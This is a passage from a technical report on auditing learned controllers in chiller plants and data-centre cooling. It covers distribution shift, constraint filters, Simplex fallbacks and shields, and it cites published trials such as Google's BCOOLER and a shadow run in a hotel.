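# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Failures in Deployed Machine Learning Control Systems by Audit

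## Rule violations and silent drift in learned control systems

A learned controller is a control system whose decisions depend on a model fitted to data. Operators of buildings, data centres, chemical plants and power grids use learned controllers to set temperatures, valve positions and other operating values, or to advise the people who set them. The model learns from records of past operation, which cover a certain range of weather, load and equipment condition. The training distribution consists of that range and the relationships among its variables. An input unlike those this distribution would produce is out-of-distribution (OOD).

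A learned controller may break a limit that engineers specified in advance, and a few lines of code can detect the violation. It may also stay within every limit and still run the plant badly without triggering an alarm, often because conditions have moved away from the training data. These silent failures are the main reason for audit, which means checking a sample or record of decisions against evidence that does not come from the controller.

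### A learned controller in a chiller plant

A chiller plant makes cold water for a large building or a data centre. Chillers, which are big refrigeration machines, cool the water to around 7 °C. Pumps send it to coils, where it absorbs heat from the air, and it returns at around 12 °C. A second water circuit carries the heat from the chillers to cooling towers outside.

Sensors measure temperatures, flows, pressures and electrical power. Every few minutes, the model uses these readings to predict how much power the plant would draw under a candidate set of setpoints. A setpoint is a target value, such as a water temperature, that a lower-level control loop tries to hold. The learned controller compares many candidate sets and issues the one with the lowest predicted power.

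A conventional local control loop, with no learned components, then compares the measured water temperature with the setpoint many times a minute and moves a valve, or loads and unloads a compressor, to correct any difference. Below this loop, hard-wired switches stop a compressor if the refrigerant pressure gets too high or the water flow fails, regardless of the software's commands.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement in general terms, using a method from safety engineering. A controller holds a model of the process, acts on it through actuators and receives feedback from sensors. Safety, in this account, means that the system stays within set constraints, and a hierarchy of controllers can create a hazard even when every part works as designed. This matters in a chiller plant,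 where the local loop can hold a poor setpoint perfectly without ever tripping the protection. The constraint view also has a gap, because a plant that wastes a fifth of its electricity while staying within all its limits counts as under control.

### Two kinds of failure on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A rule violation is an action or measured quantity that breaches a written limit. If the plant's limits on supply water are 5 and 10 °C, a controller request for water below 5 °C is a violation, and so is a measured water temperature above 10 °C. A silent failure is wrong or degraded control that breaks no written rule and raises no alarm. Both can happen whether or not the inputs resemble the training data.

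| | Rule violation | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | On an ordinary July afternoon the controller requests supply water at 4.5 °C. | On an ordinary spring morning the controller runs two chillers where one would do. All temperatures stay in range. |
| OOD input | In a heat wave beyond any in the data, the controller starts a third chiller too late and the supply water reaches 11 °C. | A new server hall adds heavy load on winter nights, a combination absent from the data. The water stays at 7 °C, but the plant draws 15% more power than it needs. |

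A limit check catches the rule violations whether or not the input is familiar, and a constraint filter can block a forbidden request before it reaches the plant. A detector for unfamiliar inputs may flag the heat wave and the new server hall. None of these catches the controller running an unneeded second chiller on the spring morning.

An unfamiliar input does not always lead to failure. On the coldest morning on record at a site, it may be obvious that the right decision is to run a single chiller at its lowest load, and the model may well choose that. An OOD alarm would correctly flag the input as unusual, but the operator could not use it to judge whether the decision was right.

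Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw this separation as a map. The outermost region holds everything a system could encounter. Inside it is the operational design domain, the conditions in which the designers commit to showing that the system is safe. The model's learned region covers only part of that domain because the data are incomplete, and it has holes where the model learned wrongly. Their example is a traffic-sign reader built for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain. A rare European sign with few training images is inside the domain but beyond the model's coverage. A sign that the model failed to learn because its training settings favoured the overall score is in one of the holes.

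The review describes these holes as out-of-distribution in one passage and in-distribution in another. This inconsistency matters in practice because inputs that fall into the holes look ordinary, so an operator who checks only how closely new inputs resemble training inputs will miss the holes.

### How conditions move away from the training data

The terms for distribution shift don't clearly separate how quickly a change arrives, what it alters and where it comes from. A chiller plant can provide an example of each.

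A single odd input can be brief, as when a loose wire makes an outdoor sensor read −40 °C for one minute in August. A program that scores each reading separately has a good chance of catching it, just as out-of-distribution (OOD) scores have a good chance of catching strange images on a production line.

Gradual drift builds up over months. The sensor on the returning water drifts by 0.1 °C each month, so no reading looks unusual compared with the previous day's. After a year, the controller is using a temperature that is more than a degree off. To detect this, an engineer has to compare periods far apart or check the sensor against a second thermometer.

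Let *x* be the inputs (weather, load, setpoints) and *y* the outcome, here the power drawn. In covariate shift, *p(x)*, how often each input occurs, changes while *p(y|x)*, the relation between input and outcome, stays the same. For example, when a tenant with many computers moves in, the plant spends far more hours at high load but responds to high load exactly as before. Whether the controller performs worse depends on how well the model learned the high-load range.

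Concept drift is a change in *p(y|x)*. For example, when scale builds up inside the condenser tubes, the same weather, load and setpoints require more power. Detecting this takes data on outcomes. A monitor that looks only at inputs cannot find it, however sensitive it is, because the inputs have not changed. Hodge and colleagues, who define the terms for classifiers, use "concept shift" to mean that the correct labels for given inputs have changed.

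Real faults do not always fit one category. Hodge and colleagues list sensor faults among the causes of covariate shift, along with a program that expects Celsius in a system that works in Fahrenheit. This seems only partly right for a controller. If a thermometer reads 2 °C low, the distribution of readings moves, but so does the power that goes with any given reading, so both *p(x)* and *p(y|x)* change. The review also reports a distinction that fits plants better, drawn from work on reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and reward. It separates sensory shifts, which change the observations but not the physics, as the faulty thermometer does, from semantic shifts, which change the physics, as scale in the tubes does.

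Feedback-induced shift is a change in operating conditions caused by the controller's own decisions. Suppose the operators always kept the cooling-tower water near 24 °C, so nearly all the training data were collected near that temperature. The learned controller predicts savings at 17 °C and lowers the water temperature to that level. The plant now runs every day in conditions that are rare in the training data, though neither the weather nor the equipment has changed. The input distribution depends on the control policy π, the rule that turns readings into setpoints. The training data came from *p*<sub>old</sub>*(x)*, and deploying the controller changes the distribution to *p*<sub>new</sub>*(x)*.

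The search for low predicted power makes this worse. If 20 candidate settings would all draw the same power, and the model's error on each is independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 kW, the lowest prediction will be about 19 kW too low on average, because choosing the lowest prediction favours settings whose power the model underestimates. Errors tend to be larger where data are thin, so the search also favours settings at which the plant has seldom run.

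### Limits and references

A rule check needs a measurement and a limit, but no knowledge of how the controlled system works. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review of safety checks for robots and other machines, writes each rule as *c(a, s) ≤ 0*, where *a* is the proposed action and *s* is the estimated state of the system. For the chiller's 5 °C floor, *c* is 5 minus the requested temperature. A request for 4.5 °C gives 0.5, which is above zero, so the request fails the check.

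No such comparison is possible for a silent failure. Whether 210 kW is too much for the chillers to draw depends on what a well-run plant would have drawn in the same hour. No instrument measures that, so someone has to construct a reference.

An auditor can check a cooling plant for silent drift with an energy balance. Water that flows at 50 kg per second and returns 5 °C warmer carries about 1,050 kW of heat (the flow times the temperature difference times water's heat capacity, 4.19 kJ per kg per °C). If the plant draws 210 kW of electricity, it delivers five units of cooling per unit of electricity. If it delivered 5.8 a year ago under the same conditions, something has got worse. But the energy balance is also subject to error. An error of 0.5 °C in the temperature difference changes the computed cooling by 10%, and the drop from 5.8 to 5 is only 14%. An auditor may therefore want more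 than one reference, such as a second instrument, a slower calculation that engineers trust, the building's electricity use before the controller was installed, or an inspection in person.

Rule checks also depend on accurate measurements. If the supply thermometer reads 7 °C while the water is at 11 °C, the limit check passes. In a similar case, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres a second needs 0.95 m to stop, including its reaction time and a safety margin, but can rely on only 0.8 m of clearance. Its map is out of date and shows a clear aisle. A check on the wording of the instruction passes because moving to a pallet is harmless, and the low-level controller accepts the speed command because it treats the map as valid.

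Or's definition of a silent failure also includes cases where the system approved an action on insufficient evidence and the action happened to be fine. An auditor might well adopt that stricter standard, since a lucky decision on a bad sensor reading deserves attention. However, Or heads a company in this field, and the robot is an invented example.

Whether a failure is silent also depends on the instruments on site. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls a failure incidental if the right measurement could reveal it from the available signals, and structural if no calculation on those signals could. Incidental failures are easy to fix. For example, a plant that already logs flow and power can start computing its efficiency right away. A plant with only one thermometer and nothing to check it against may have a structural failure, which would take another thermometer to detect, not more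 software on the same data.

### Testing, monitoring and audit

Pre-deployment testing uses simulation and recorded data that the model did not learn from. Hodge and colleagues call for independent testers and separate datasets, so that the people who built the model do not also choose the tests. However careful the testers are, their data cover only conditions that someone already recorded or thought to simulate.

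Shadow running extends testing to live inputs. The new controller computes and logs its decisions while the old controller continues to run the plant. This tests the model on current weather and sensors, but it cannot reveal feedback-induced shift, because the plant never enters the conditions that the new decisions would have created.

A runtime monitor is a program that checks inputs, outputs or plant state while the controller runs, using the sensor readings available at that moment. Its main advantage is that it can still change the outcome by switching the plant to a simpler fallback controller that engineers trust when a check fails. But a monitor usually reads the same sensors as the controller, so a sensor fault can affect both. Some outcomes, such as energy use over a whole week, are also known too late for the monitor to act on them.

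An audit examines the record after the decisions have been made. Its drawback is detection delay, the time from the start of a failure to the alarm or finding, which can run to weeks or months. Its advantage is that the auditor can use evidence that was unavailable at the moment of decision, including the utility's own meter, a calibrated thermometer, the maintenance log, and days on which the operators went back to the old controller for comparison. An audit of this kind is probably the best hope of catching the needless second chiller on a spring morning, because running it broke no limit and the morning was ordinary.

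### The public incident record

A few searches of the public incident databases found no documented failure of a learned process or cooling controller, though an exhaustive reading of the entries might find some. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers fill mainly with press reports, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. The OECD defines an incident as involving actual harm and a hazard as involving potential harm (*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*).

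The incidents in the databases mostly have little to do with industrial plants. Annotators recorded the kind of physical system involved for about 100 entries, and the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* counts 66 as software only, 16 as vehicles or mobile robots and 7 as consumer devices. It shows only the most common values, so an occasional incident at a chemical plant could be missing. The annotators also marked 35 incidents as failures of robustness, meaning that the system operated unsafely because of its surroundings, its inputs or changes in them, so OOD-type failures are fairly common in the record. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) gives a similar picture, with 72 reliability-related incidents among 126 early entries. Deaths or injuries, which are hard to overlook, occurred in 29 of the 72.

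The nearest database entries describe other kinds of failure. The OECD's *Malfunctioning AI Robots Pose Immediate Safety and Future Employment Risks* (2025) concerns factory robots that malfunctioned during testing and damaged property. The OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) mentions cooling units that wore out because AI computing draws power unevenly, but no learned controller failed. Outside the databases, The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* (2016) describes home thermostats that lost control of the heating because of a faulty software update. The owners soon noticed because their houses were cold.

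AI incident databases are hard to search by cause or industry. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared the fields of two public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Neither had a standard field for the cause or severity of an incident, and the AI Incident Database had none for the sector. The annotations behind *CSETv0* supply some of the missing information for a small share of that database's entries. Agarwal and Nene also complain of entries that do not belong, such as smog from a data centre's gas turbines. Their proposed taxonomy covers failures of ventilation, air conditioning and power grids.

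Better database fields would not fix the larger problem of getting failures into a database at all. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as its cause, record it and disclose it, and the report must then reach the database and fall within its scope. A silent failure in a cooling plant is likely to go undetected. Even if someone questions the energy bill, they can easily blame a warm summer. If an engineer does trace the loss to the model, the operator has little reason to tell a newspaper. The OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that many incidents never become public. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that no collection exists of the subtler AI agent failures that organisations find internally.

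Industrial engineers have also kept databases, with no better results. RISI, a public repository of control-system incidents, includes a phosphine leak in India and the shutdown of a gas terminal in the United States. It was last updated in January 2015. A contributor to the ISA's *Building a Resilient World* keeps another collection of control-system cases, but it is not public, so outsiders cannot check the count.

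The one available estimate of how often failures are silent comes from a different field. Bajaj collected 36 public incidents, mostly involving language-model services, and classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and the failure came to light through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The median time to detection was 2 hours for infrastructure failures such as outages and 720 hours for failures of the evaluation system itself. These figures need caution because Bajaj assigned the labels alone, and a second annotator checked only the failure class of 20 incidents. The sources also include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, which is accounting software from 1999 and not a language model. The 53% rate can't be applied to chiller plants, but it makes it hard to treat a lack of recorded industrial failures as evidence that the systems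 are working well.

Evidence on detecting failures in industrial control has to come from several kinds of cases. Google's cooling controllers are live deployments, and the hotel case includes a shadow run. The chemical-plant faults and the audits of grid screening rely on simulation. The demand forecasts of 2020 failed in real use, but they advised grid operators and did not control equipment directly. The model in production-line inspection evaluates images of products and does not set valves or temperatures.

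## Constraint checks in Google's cooling controllers

Google has used learned controllers to run live cooling plants since 2018, and its engineers have described the checks on them in some detail. These checks are effective at keeping a plant within its limits but do much less to prevent it from wasting energy within those limits.

### From advice to direct control

In 2016 the system only made recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on historical records from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Because a system could lower PUE by cooling too little, two more sets of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to keep the recommendations within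 operating limits.

Evans and Gao report that the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Their graph of a typical test day shows PUE falling when the team switched the recommendations on and rising again when they switched them off. This on-off comparison is a sound way to show an effect, but one day provides little evidence about other seasons.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators had to carry out the recommendations themselves and told the developers that this took too much effort and supervision. Google then let the system act directly. Every five minutes it collects the sensor readings, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sends the best permitted combination to the data centre.

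Operators who carry out recommendations by hand can refuse an odd one, but direct control removes that safeguard. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms in the new design. The system estimates its confidence in every candidate action and discards those with low confidence. In two-layer verification, the cloud software checks the chosen action against the operators' constraints, and the local control system then checks it against its own list. The system continuously monitors for constraint violations, and any violation triggers automatic failover to a neutral state. The transfer is smooth to avoid sudden changes in the plant. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication. The site's older rules remain as a backup, and operators can override the AI at any time.

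The second layer of verification helps if the cloud software has a fault or its list of constraints contains a mistake. But both layers compare actions with written limits, so a wasteful action within those limits passes both.

Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result. This restriction may be the best protection against feedback-induced shift, although it is not among the eight mechanisms, because it stops the controller from taking the plant far from settings the operators know.

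Gamble and Gao report that energy savings grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. They compare the energy used per unit of cooling with the sites' performance before AI control. Their graph shows a trailing twelve-month figure, which evens out the seasons, but the measured savings also include the effect of any other improvements at the sites.

### How BCOOLER chooses an action

DeepMind and Google later worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, to adapt the data centre controller to ordinary buildings. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe the result, BCOOLER, in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it on a university's chiller plant and on a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

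BCOOLER receives 50 readings, which the engineers selected from 176 available ones, and sets 12 actions. These include water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps and cooling towers to run. It works in five-minute steps:

1. The program generates about 100,000 candidate combinations of actions, all of which satisfy 59 constraints on the actions themselves. Even a coarse grid would hold about 10 million combinations without those constraints.
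2. Ten neural networks predict what each candidate would do over the next 15 minutes. They predict the energy use and 24 readings that have limits, such as the temperature of the supply water. For a reading with an upper limit, they predict its highest value in that period.
3. For each limited reading, the program takes the mean *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* of the ten predictions. With an upper limit *u*, it keeps a candidate only if *μ + ασ ≤ u*. The number *α* sets how cautious the filter is, and BCOOLER used 1.
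4. In 95% of steps, the program sends the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding *α* times the standard deviation of the energy predictions as a penalty. In the other 5% it explores, choosing at random with a strong preference for candidates that might save energy and on which the networks disagree.

The networks retrain daily on all the data collected so far. A month of operation supplies only about 10,000 examples, so the exploration is important for collecting data on settings that the plant would otherwise seldom use.

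The ten networks, together called an ensemble, have the same structure and learn from the same records, but they start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders. Their predictions are usually similar where records are plentiful, but the data constrain them less where records are sparse, so a large *σ* is a warning of unfamiliar conditions.

BCOOLER has no separate alarm for such conditions, but the filter can act as one. Suppose the limit on the supply water is 7.0 °C and the networks predict 6.4 °C on average. With *α* = 1, the candidate fails if *σ* exceeds 0.6 °C. In very strange weather every candidate might fail this way, and BCOOLER returns control to the building's conventional controller whenever no candidate is left. The empty lists that Luo and colleagues describe occurred instead because some of the constraints contradicted each other.

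### Guaranteed limits and predicted limits

An action constraint limits what the controller may request, for example a chiller setpoint of at most 42 °F (5.6 °C). The controller can guarantee that its requests stay within the limit because it chooses the setpoint and can drop any candidate above it. This guarantee does not cover how the plant will respond.

An observation constraint limits future sensor readings, for example by requiring the water temperature to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C) over the next 15 minutes. These readings depend on the weather, the load and the state of the equipment as well as on the setpoints. Luo and colleagues designed the filter to satisfy these constraints if the prediction model is correct, and found that they could not guarantee more. The site managers could tolerate a small amount of violation.

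In an illustrative example, the model wrongly predicts a mean of 6.4 °C with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, and the limit is 7.0 °C. With *α* set to 2, which is more cautious than BCOOLER's own setting, the filter computes 6.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.8 °C and passes the action.

Suppose the plant has drifted, perhaps because a chiller has lost capacity, and the same action lets the water reach 7.5 °C. The inputs look the same as before, and the ten networks were all trained on data from before the drift, so their predictions still agree on 6.4 °C and the action still passes at 6.8 °C. In a separate case, the water reaches only 6.9 °C, but the plant uses a fifth more energy than it should.

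| Check | Water reaches 7.5 °C | Water reaches 6.9 °C, energy use up by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the requested setpoints | Pass | Pass |
| Filter on predicted temperature | Passes at 6.8 °C | Passes at 6.8 °C |
| Disagreement among the networks | Low, no warning | Low, no warning |
| Limit on the measured temperature | Fails, if the thermometer is accurate | Passes |
| Earlier predictions compared with later readings | Temperature 1.1 °C above the prediction | Temperature 0.5 °C and energy use a fifth above the prediction |
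| Current efficiency compared with efficiency before the drift | May find a loss | Finds the loss, if weather and load are comparable |

The limit on measured temperature detects the 7.5 °C case quickly, but only after the water is too warm. Detecting the wasted energy requires comparison with a reference.

The controller's own earlier predictions are the easiest reference to obtain, since the program has already computed them. But with daily retraining, records from the drifted plant accumulate, the networks gradually learn the higher energy use as normal, and the gap between prediction and reading closes. An auditor who wants to use this comparison therefore needs a saved copy of the model from before the suspected drift.

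### Ten networks with the same fault

The models in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction when nothing in the plant has changed. BCOOLER's first training data came from the conventional controller, which follows fixed rules, so many of the actions had the same value throughout the records. Luo and colleagues found that the model often ignored the actions and predicted from the other readings alone. Its average error on the records was low, but the controller compares the predicted effects of different actions, and a model that ignores actions predicts hardly any difference between them.

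Disagreement between the networks does not reliably reveal this kind of fault. If all ten ignore the actions, they can all predict the same energy use for a good setting and a bad one, and *σ* stays small. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on autonomous vehicles and similar machines, warns that redundant copies of learned components remain vulnerable to correlated faults. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automation in critical industries, notes that the nuclear industry's main concern is a software fault common to every identical copy, and that the established defence is diversity of design. For a chiller plant, a simple physical calculation of the expected power would provide that diversity, because it does not learn from the same records.

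Luo and colleagues exposed the fault with what they call model unit tests. Using historical data and help from cooling experts, they listed a few dozen relationships that a correct model should reproduce. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of around 200 tons (about 700 kW of cooling), but less at 800 tons. For each test, they took a real moment from the records, changed one action, held everything else fixed and compared the predicted change in energy with the expected change. They then scaled the errors to be comparable and averaged them over all the tests. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

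To repair the model, the engineers removed many of the inputs and gave different groups of predictions their own inputs. To capture some relationships, such as the effect of the condenser water pumps, they also trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, even though the conventional controller had produced about ten times as much. They accepted a higher average prediction error to get a model that responded correctly to actions. This matters to anyone who audits a learned controller, because average prediction error is often the first figure a developer offers.

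Before deployment, a test of this kind can find a model that misjudges the needless second chiller on a spring morning. In the live trials, though, hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run. The chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, and the engineers found that planning so far ahead made learning harder. An audit of BCOOLER would have to examine those rules as well as the networks.

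The unit tests also go out of date, because their expected values come partly from old records. After a large change in the plant, a model that has correctly learned the new behaviour could fail the tests, while an outdated model could pass.

### The live trials

Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and Trane's conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days, so that both worked in similar weather and with a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's actions still affected the plant. They grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and building load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time the plant spent in it.

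BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other than a conventional controller that engineers had already tuned, so the gain over an average plant may well be larger. The savings were greatest in cool weather at low load and smallest in hot weather at high load, when the equipment runs near its capacity and leaves the controller few choices. The savings also grew during the trial. More data, software fixes and milder autumn weather are possible reasons, but their effects could not be separated. Neither trial covered a full year, so performance in the missing seasons is untested.

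The constraint results come from one site. BCOOLER satisfied the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Both controllers sometimes violated a constraint because it was too tight, and the team worked with Trane to correct it. They also relaxed constraints several times because the conventional controller had taken an action that BCOOLER's rules forbade. These corrections seem reasonable, since the site managers had never had to write their constraints down so exactly. But an auditor can conclude little from a compliance rate without knowing who changed the limits during the period and why.

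Running the two controllers on alternate days is a strong test of whether the learned controller beats the old one, but it cannot detect a loss that affects both. If scale in the condenser makes the plant use a fifth more energy under either controller, the conventional controller's consumption rises from 100 to 120 units and BCOOLER's from 91 to about 109, so the measured saving is still 9%.

### Fouling, drifting sensors and dirty data

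Luo and colleagues expected the plant to change while they were learning from it, and it did. Chillers lost capacity slowly as they fouled, as expected, but they recover abruptly when someone cleans them. Temperature sensor readings drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensors. Several times during the trials, engineers also changed the software that turns BCOOLER's actions into equipment commands.

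A simple check can detect sensor drift when only one chiller is running. Essentially the same water leaves the chiller and flows through the common supply pipe, so thermometers at the two points should nearly agree. Plotting one reading against the other reveals a steady offset, and a sudden shift in the plot marks a recalibration. The check is attractive to an auditor because it needs no model.

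At one point a thermometer inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the master thermometer on the supply pipe. The constraint on the master thermometer was 45 °F, but when the chiller was set to 45 °F, the master thermometer read 43 °F. BCOOLER learned to request 47 °F, which brought the master reading to exactly 45 °F and saved energy. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement.

It is an improvement only if the master thermometer is accurate. If the thermometer reads 2 °F low, water that it shows at 45 °F is actually at 47 °F, and the plant is breaking its limit even though its energy record looks excellent. Someone would have to put a calibrated instrument in the pipe to detect the error.

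Cleaning the data took a lot of work. The team found missing values, physically impossible values, sensors stuck on one reading, sudden jumps, and sensors whose units differed from those in the constraints. They corrected some of these and removed the rest from the training data. The checklist from the first site made cleaning the data at the second site much quicker.

Similar problems came up during live control. Automatic checks caught many of them, and the program filled short gaps with recent readings. But the team found some problems only by watching BCOOLER's performance closely or noticing that the building had taken control away from it. This suggests that automatic checks were not enough, even in a trial that some of the developers were watching.

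### Fallback controllers, Simplex and shields

The conventional controller runs the plant by default and serves as BCOOLER's fallback. BCOOLER takes over only after an operator flips a switch. The plant returns to conventional control automatically if BCOOLER violates a constraint by more than a set tolerance or fails to produce an action. The developers and Trane can also turn BCOOLER off if they dislike its recommendations. Trane then has to flip the switch by hand before BCOOLER can resume, which at least makes a person look at the plant first.

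This arrangement is a form of runtime assurance, in which a trusted part of the system supervises a part that nobody can fully verify. The classic version is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* credits to Sha (2001). *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three components. A high-performance controller may be complex and adaptive but gives no guarantees. A high-assurance controller keeps the system stable and safe, though its performance may be lower. A decision module monitors the system's state and the proposed actions, and switches between the two controllers.

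The two controllers do not have to be equally good. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises this because it lets engineers verify a simple fallback without verifying the advanced controller. In a cooling plant, a needless switch also wastes fairly little energy. Savings of 9% and 13% imply that the conventional controller uses roughly 10 to 15% more energy than BCOOLER, so an operator can reasonably switch back whenever there is reasonable doubt.

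BCOOLER falls short of a strict Simplex design in some respects. A Simplex decision module switches controllers when the system approaches an unsafe region, whereas BCOOLER's automatic switch happens only after a constraint violation exceeds the tolerance. The delay may be acceptable in a chilled-water plant, which changes slowly and has hard-wired protection, but it might not be in a chemical reactor. The conventional controller also lacks a proof of safety. It is trusted because of long experience, and it violated some of the same constraints during the trials.

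*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what the safety case for a Simplex design must examine, including shared sensors, power supplies, processors and communication links, whether the decision module detects hazards early enough, and whether the fallback can keep the system in a safe state. Shared sensors matter most for silent failure, because switching to a fallback does not help if it relies on the same faulty thermometer.

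A shield instead leaves the controller in control, but intercepts forbidden actions before they reach the plant and replaces them with permitted ones. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple shield for data centres that picks the permitted action *a′* with the smallest distance ‖*a′ − a*‖ from the requested action *a*. If the minimum permitted temperature is 5 °C and the controller requests 4.5 °C, the plant receives 5 °C. Zhang and colleagues note that such corrections can reduce performance, so they also test controllers in simulation beforehand. BCOOLER's filter partly avoids this problem because it ranks the remaining candidates by predicted energy use rather than taking the nearest one.

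A shield can hide a controller's failures from the operator, because the plant stays within its limits even if the shield corrects every second request. The log should therefore record both the action the controller requested and the action the plant carried out. BCOOLER's log should also record both, because the building management system can modify an action before passing it to the equipment.

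Neither Simplex nor shields address energy waste directly. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, the decision module and the high-assurance controller are responsible for safety and stability, while the high-performance controller is responsible for performance. The high-performance controller is the only component without guarantees, and no other component in this design checks how well it performs.

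### Newer controllers and the evidence on ageing

Google's controllers are no longer the only ones in live use. Zhan et al. (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report 2,000 hours of experiments in a production data centre, with energy savings of 14 to 21% in the cooling system and no violations of safety or operational constraints. Phaidra, which sells learned cooling controllers, announced in March 2026 that the cloud company CoreWeave was extending Phaidra's controller throughout its liquid-cooled data centres (Phaidra, 2026). The company says in its press release that live tests reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional loops.

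Phaidra reports that when a large AI job starts, thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds. Luo and colleagues (2022) described cooling demand in Google's data centres as relatively stable compared with demand in commercial buildings. If an operator filled a data centre with AI hardware, a controller trained there under steady demand would face unfamiliar inputs, and they would change too quickly for a five-minute control cycle to follow.

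Developers can try to prepare a model for conditions that have not yet occurred at the plant. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes adding simulated data on such conditions to the historical records, and training in a simulator because learning on the live plant could overheat it. How well this protects the plant depends on the simulator's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report a 4.09% saving on a digital twin, a detailed simulation that they calibrated with data from a real data centre. The twin's average error in total cooling power was 1.86%, close to half the saving, and the error may be larger at settings that the real plant has seldom used.

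Much of the research stops at this stage. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of data centre control, including cooling and the scheduling of computing work. Of these, 18 relied only on simulation or recorded data, and 5 reported results from real equipment, 3 of them from production facilities. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the exact counts could shift, but the shortage of field evidence is clear. The benchmark *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes moving controllers from simulation to a small testbed, then to shadow running, and finally to supervised control. Its trained controllers had not yet reached the testbed.

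Evidence on how learned cooling controllers perform after several years in a data centre is even harder to find. Ullah and colleagues mention a field report of degradation under changing conditions, but in ordinary buildings. Luo and colleagues' account of fouled chillers and drifting sensors is therefore still among the most useful descriptions of how such a controller can go wrong, though it draws on trials of only three months each.

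## Shadow running and an energy baseline in a hotel

Few learned building controllers get as far as BCOOLER did. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an older review in which only 11% of the reinforcement-learning studies had reached a real building. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that has run in shadow on 104 air-conditioning units in a hotel since 19 September 2026. It computes valve positions every five minutes, but the hotel's conventional controls don't use them. It has never controlled a building, so nobody knows yet whether it saves energy. But its developers built in several checks that an auditor can use, and they are unusually open about what went wrong.

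Each unit blows air over a coil that carries cold water, and a valve sets how much water flows. The new system adds three models on a small computer in the building. A forecaster predicts each unit's temperature five minutes ahead. A controller trained by reinforcement learning proposes a valve position. An energy baseline estimates how much energy the hotel would have used under its conventional controls, and it takes no input from the other two models. The shadow run is at one hotel and the energy baseline at another, so the two have not yet run together.

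### Fixed rules around the valve

Every proposed position passes through rules that contain no learned parameters, so no amount of training can loosen them. If *v* is the last position that the valve actually received and *a* is the request, the rules first compute

*v*<sub>new</sub> = clip(*v* + clip(*a* − *v*, −10, 10), 0, 100),

where clip cuts a number off at the given bounds. With the valve at 30% open and a request for 80%, the result is 40%. A hold rule then keeps each position for three cycles and ignores changes smaller than 2 percentage points. These rules need no prediction, unlike BCOOLER's temperature filter. They limit the speed of the valve but not where it ends up, so a controller that keeps requesting a fully open valve gets there from fully closed in ten moves.

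Each unit starts in shadow. The software can promote it to active control after at least five hours if the predicted violation rate is below 40%, and an operator can also promote it by hand. The software demotes the unit automatically if the measured rate reaches 60%. These thresholds are loose, possibly because the conventional controls often miss the comfort range too. In a simulated comparison on one unit, the learned controller reduced comfort violations only from 57.4% to 42.3%. Still, a unit in violation 55% of the time would keep its new controller, and neither threshold measures energy wasted within the comfort limits.

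Promotion does not move a valve unless someone has also registered the unit as live. Tests during development found that 78 of the 104 units showed an active status while the software was sending them no commands. The mistake was harmless, but an auditor who counted active units from the status labels would have miscounted. The record of commands that reached the building is better evidence, and Ali and colleagues found no commands from the learned controller in it.

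Every abnormal path in the program writes to a single error log, so anyone can check a claim of zero errors by opening the file and seeing that it is empty. This check is easy but depends on the logging working, which an auditor can test by feeding in an impossible reading and looking for a new line. It also misses silent failures, because they follow the program's normal path and write nothing to the log.

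### Five gates in front of the forecaster

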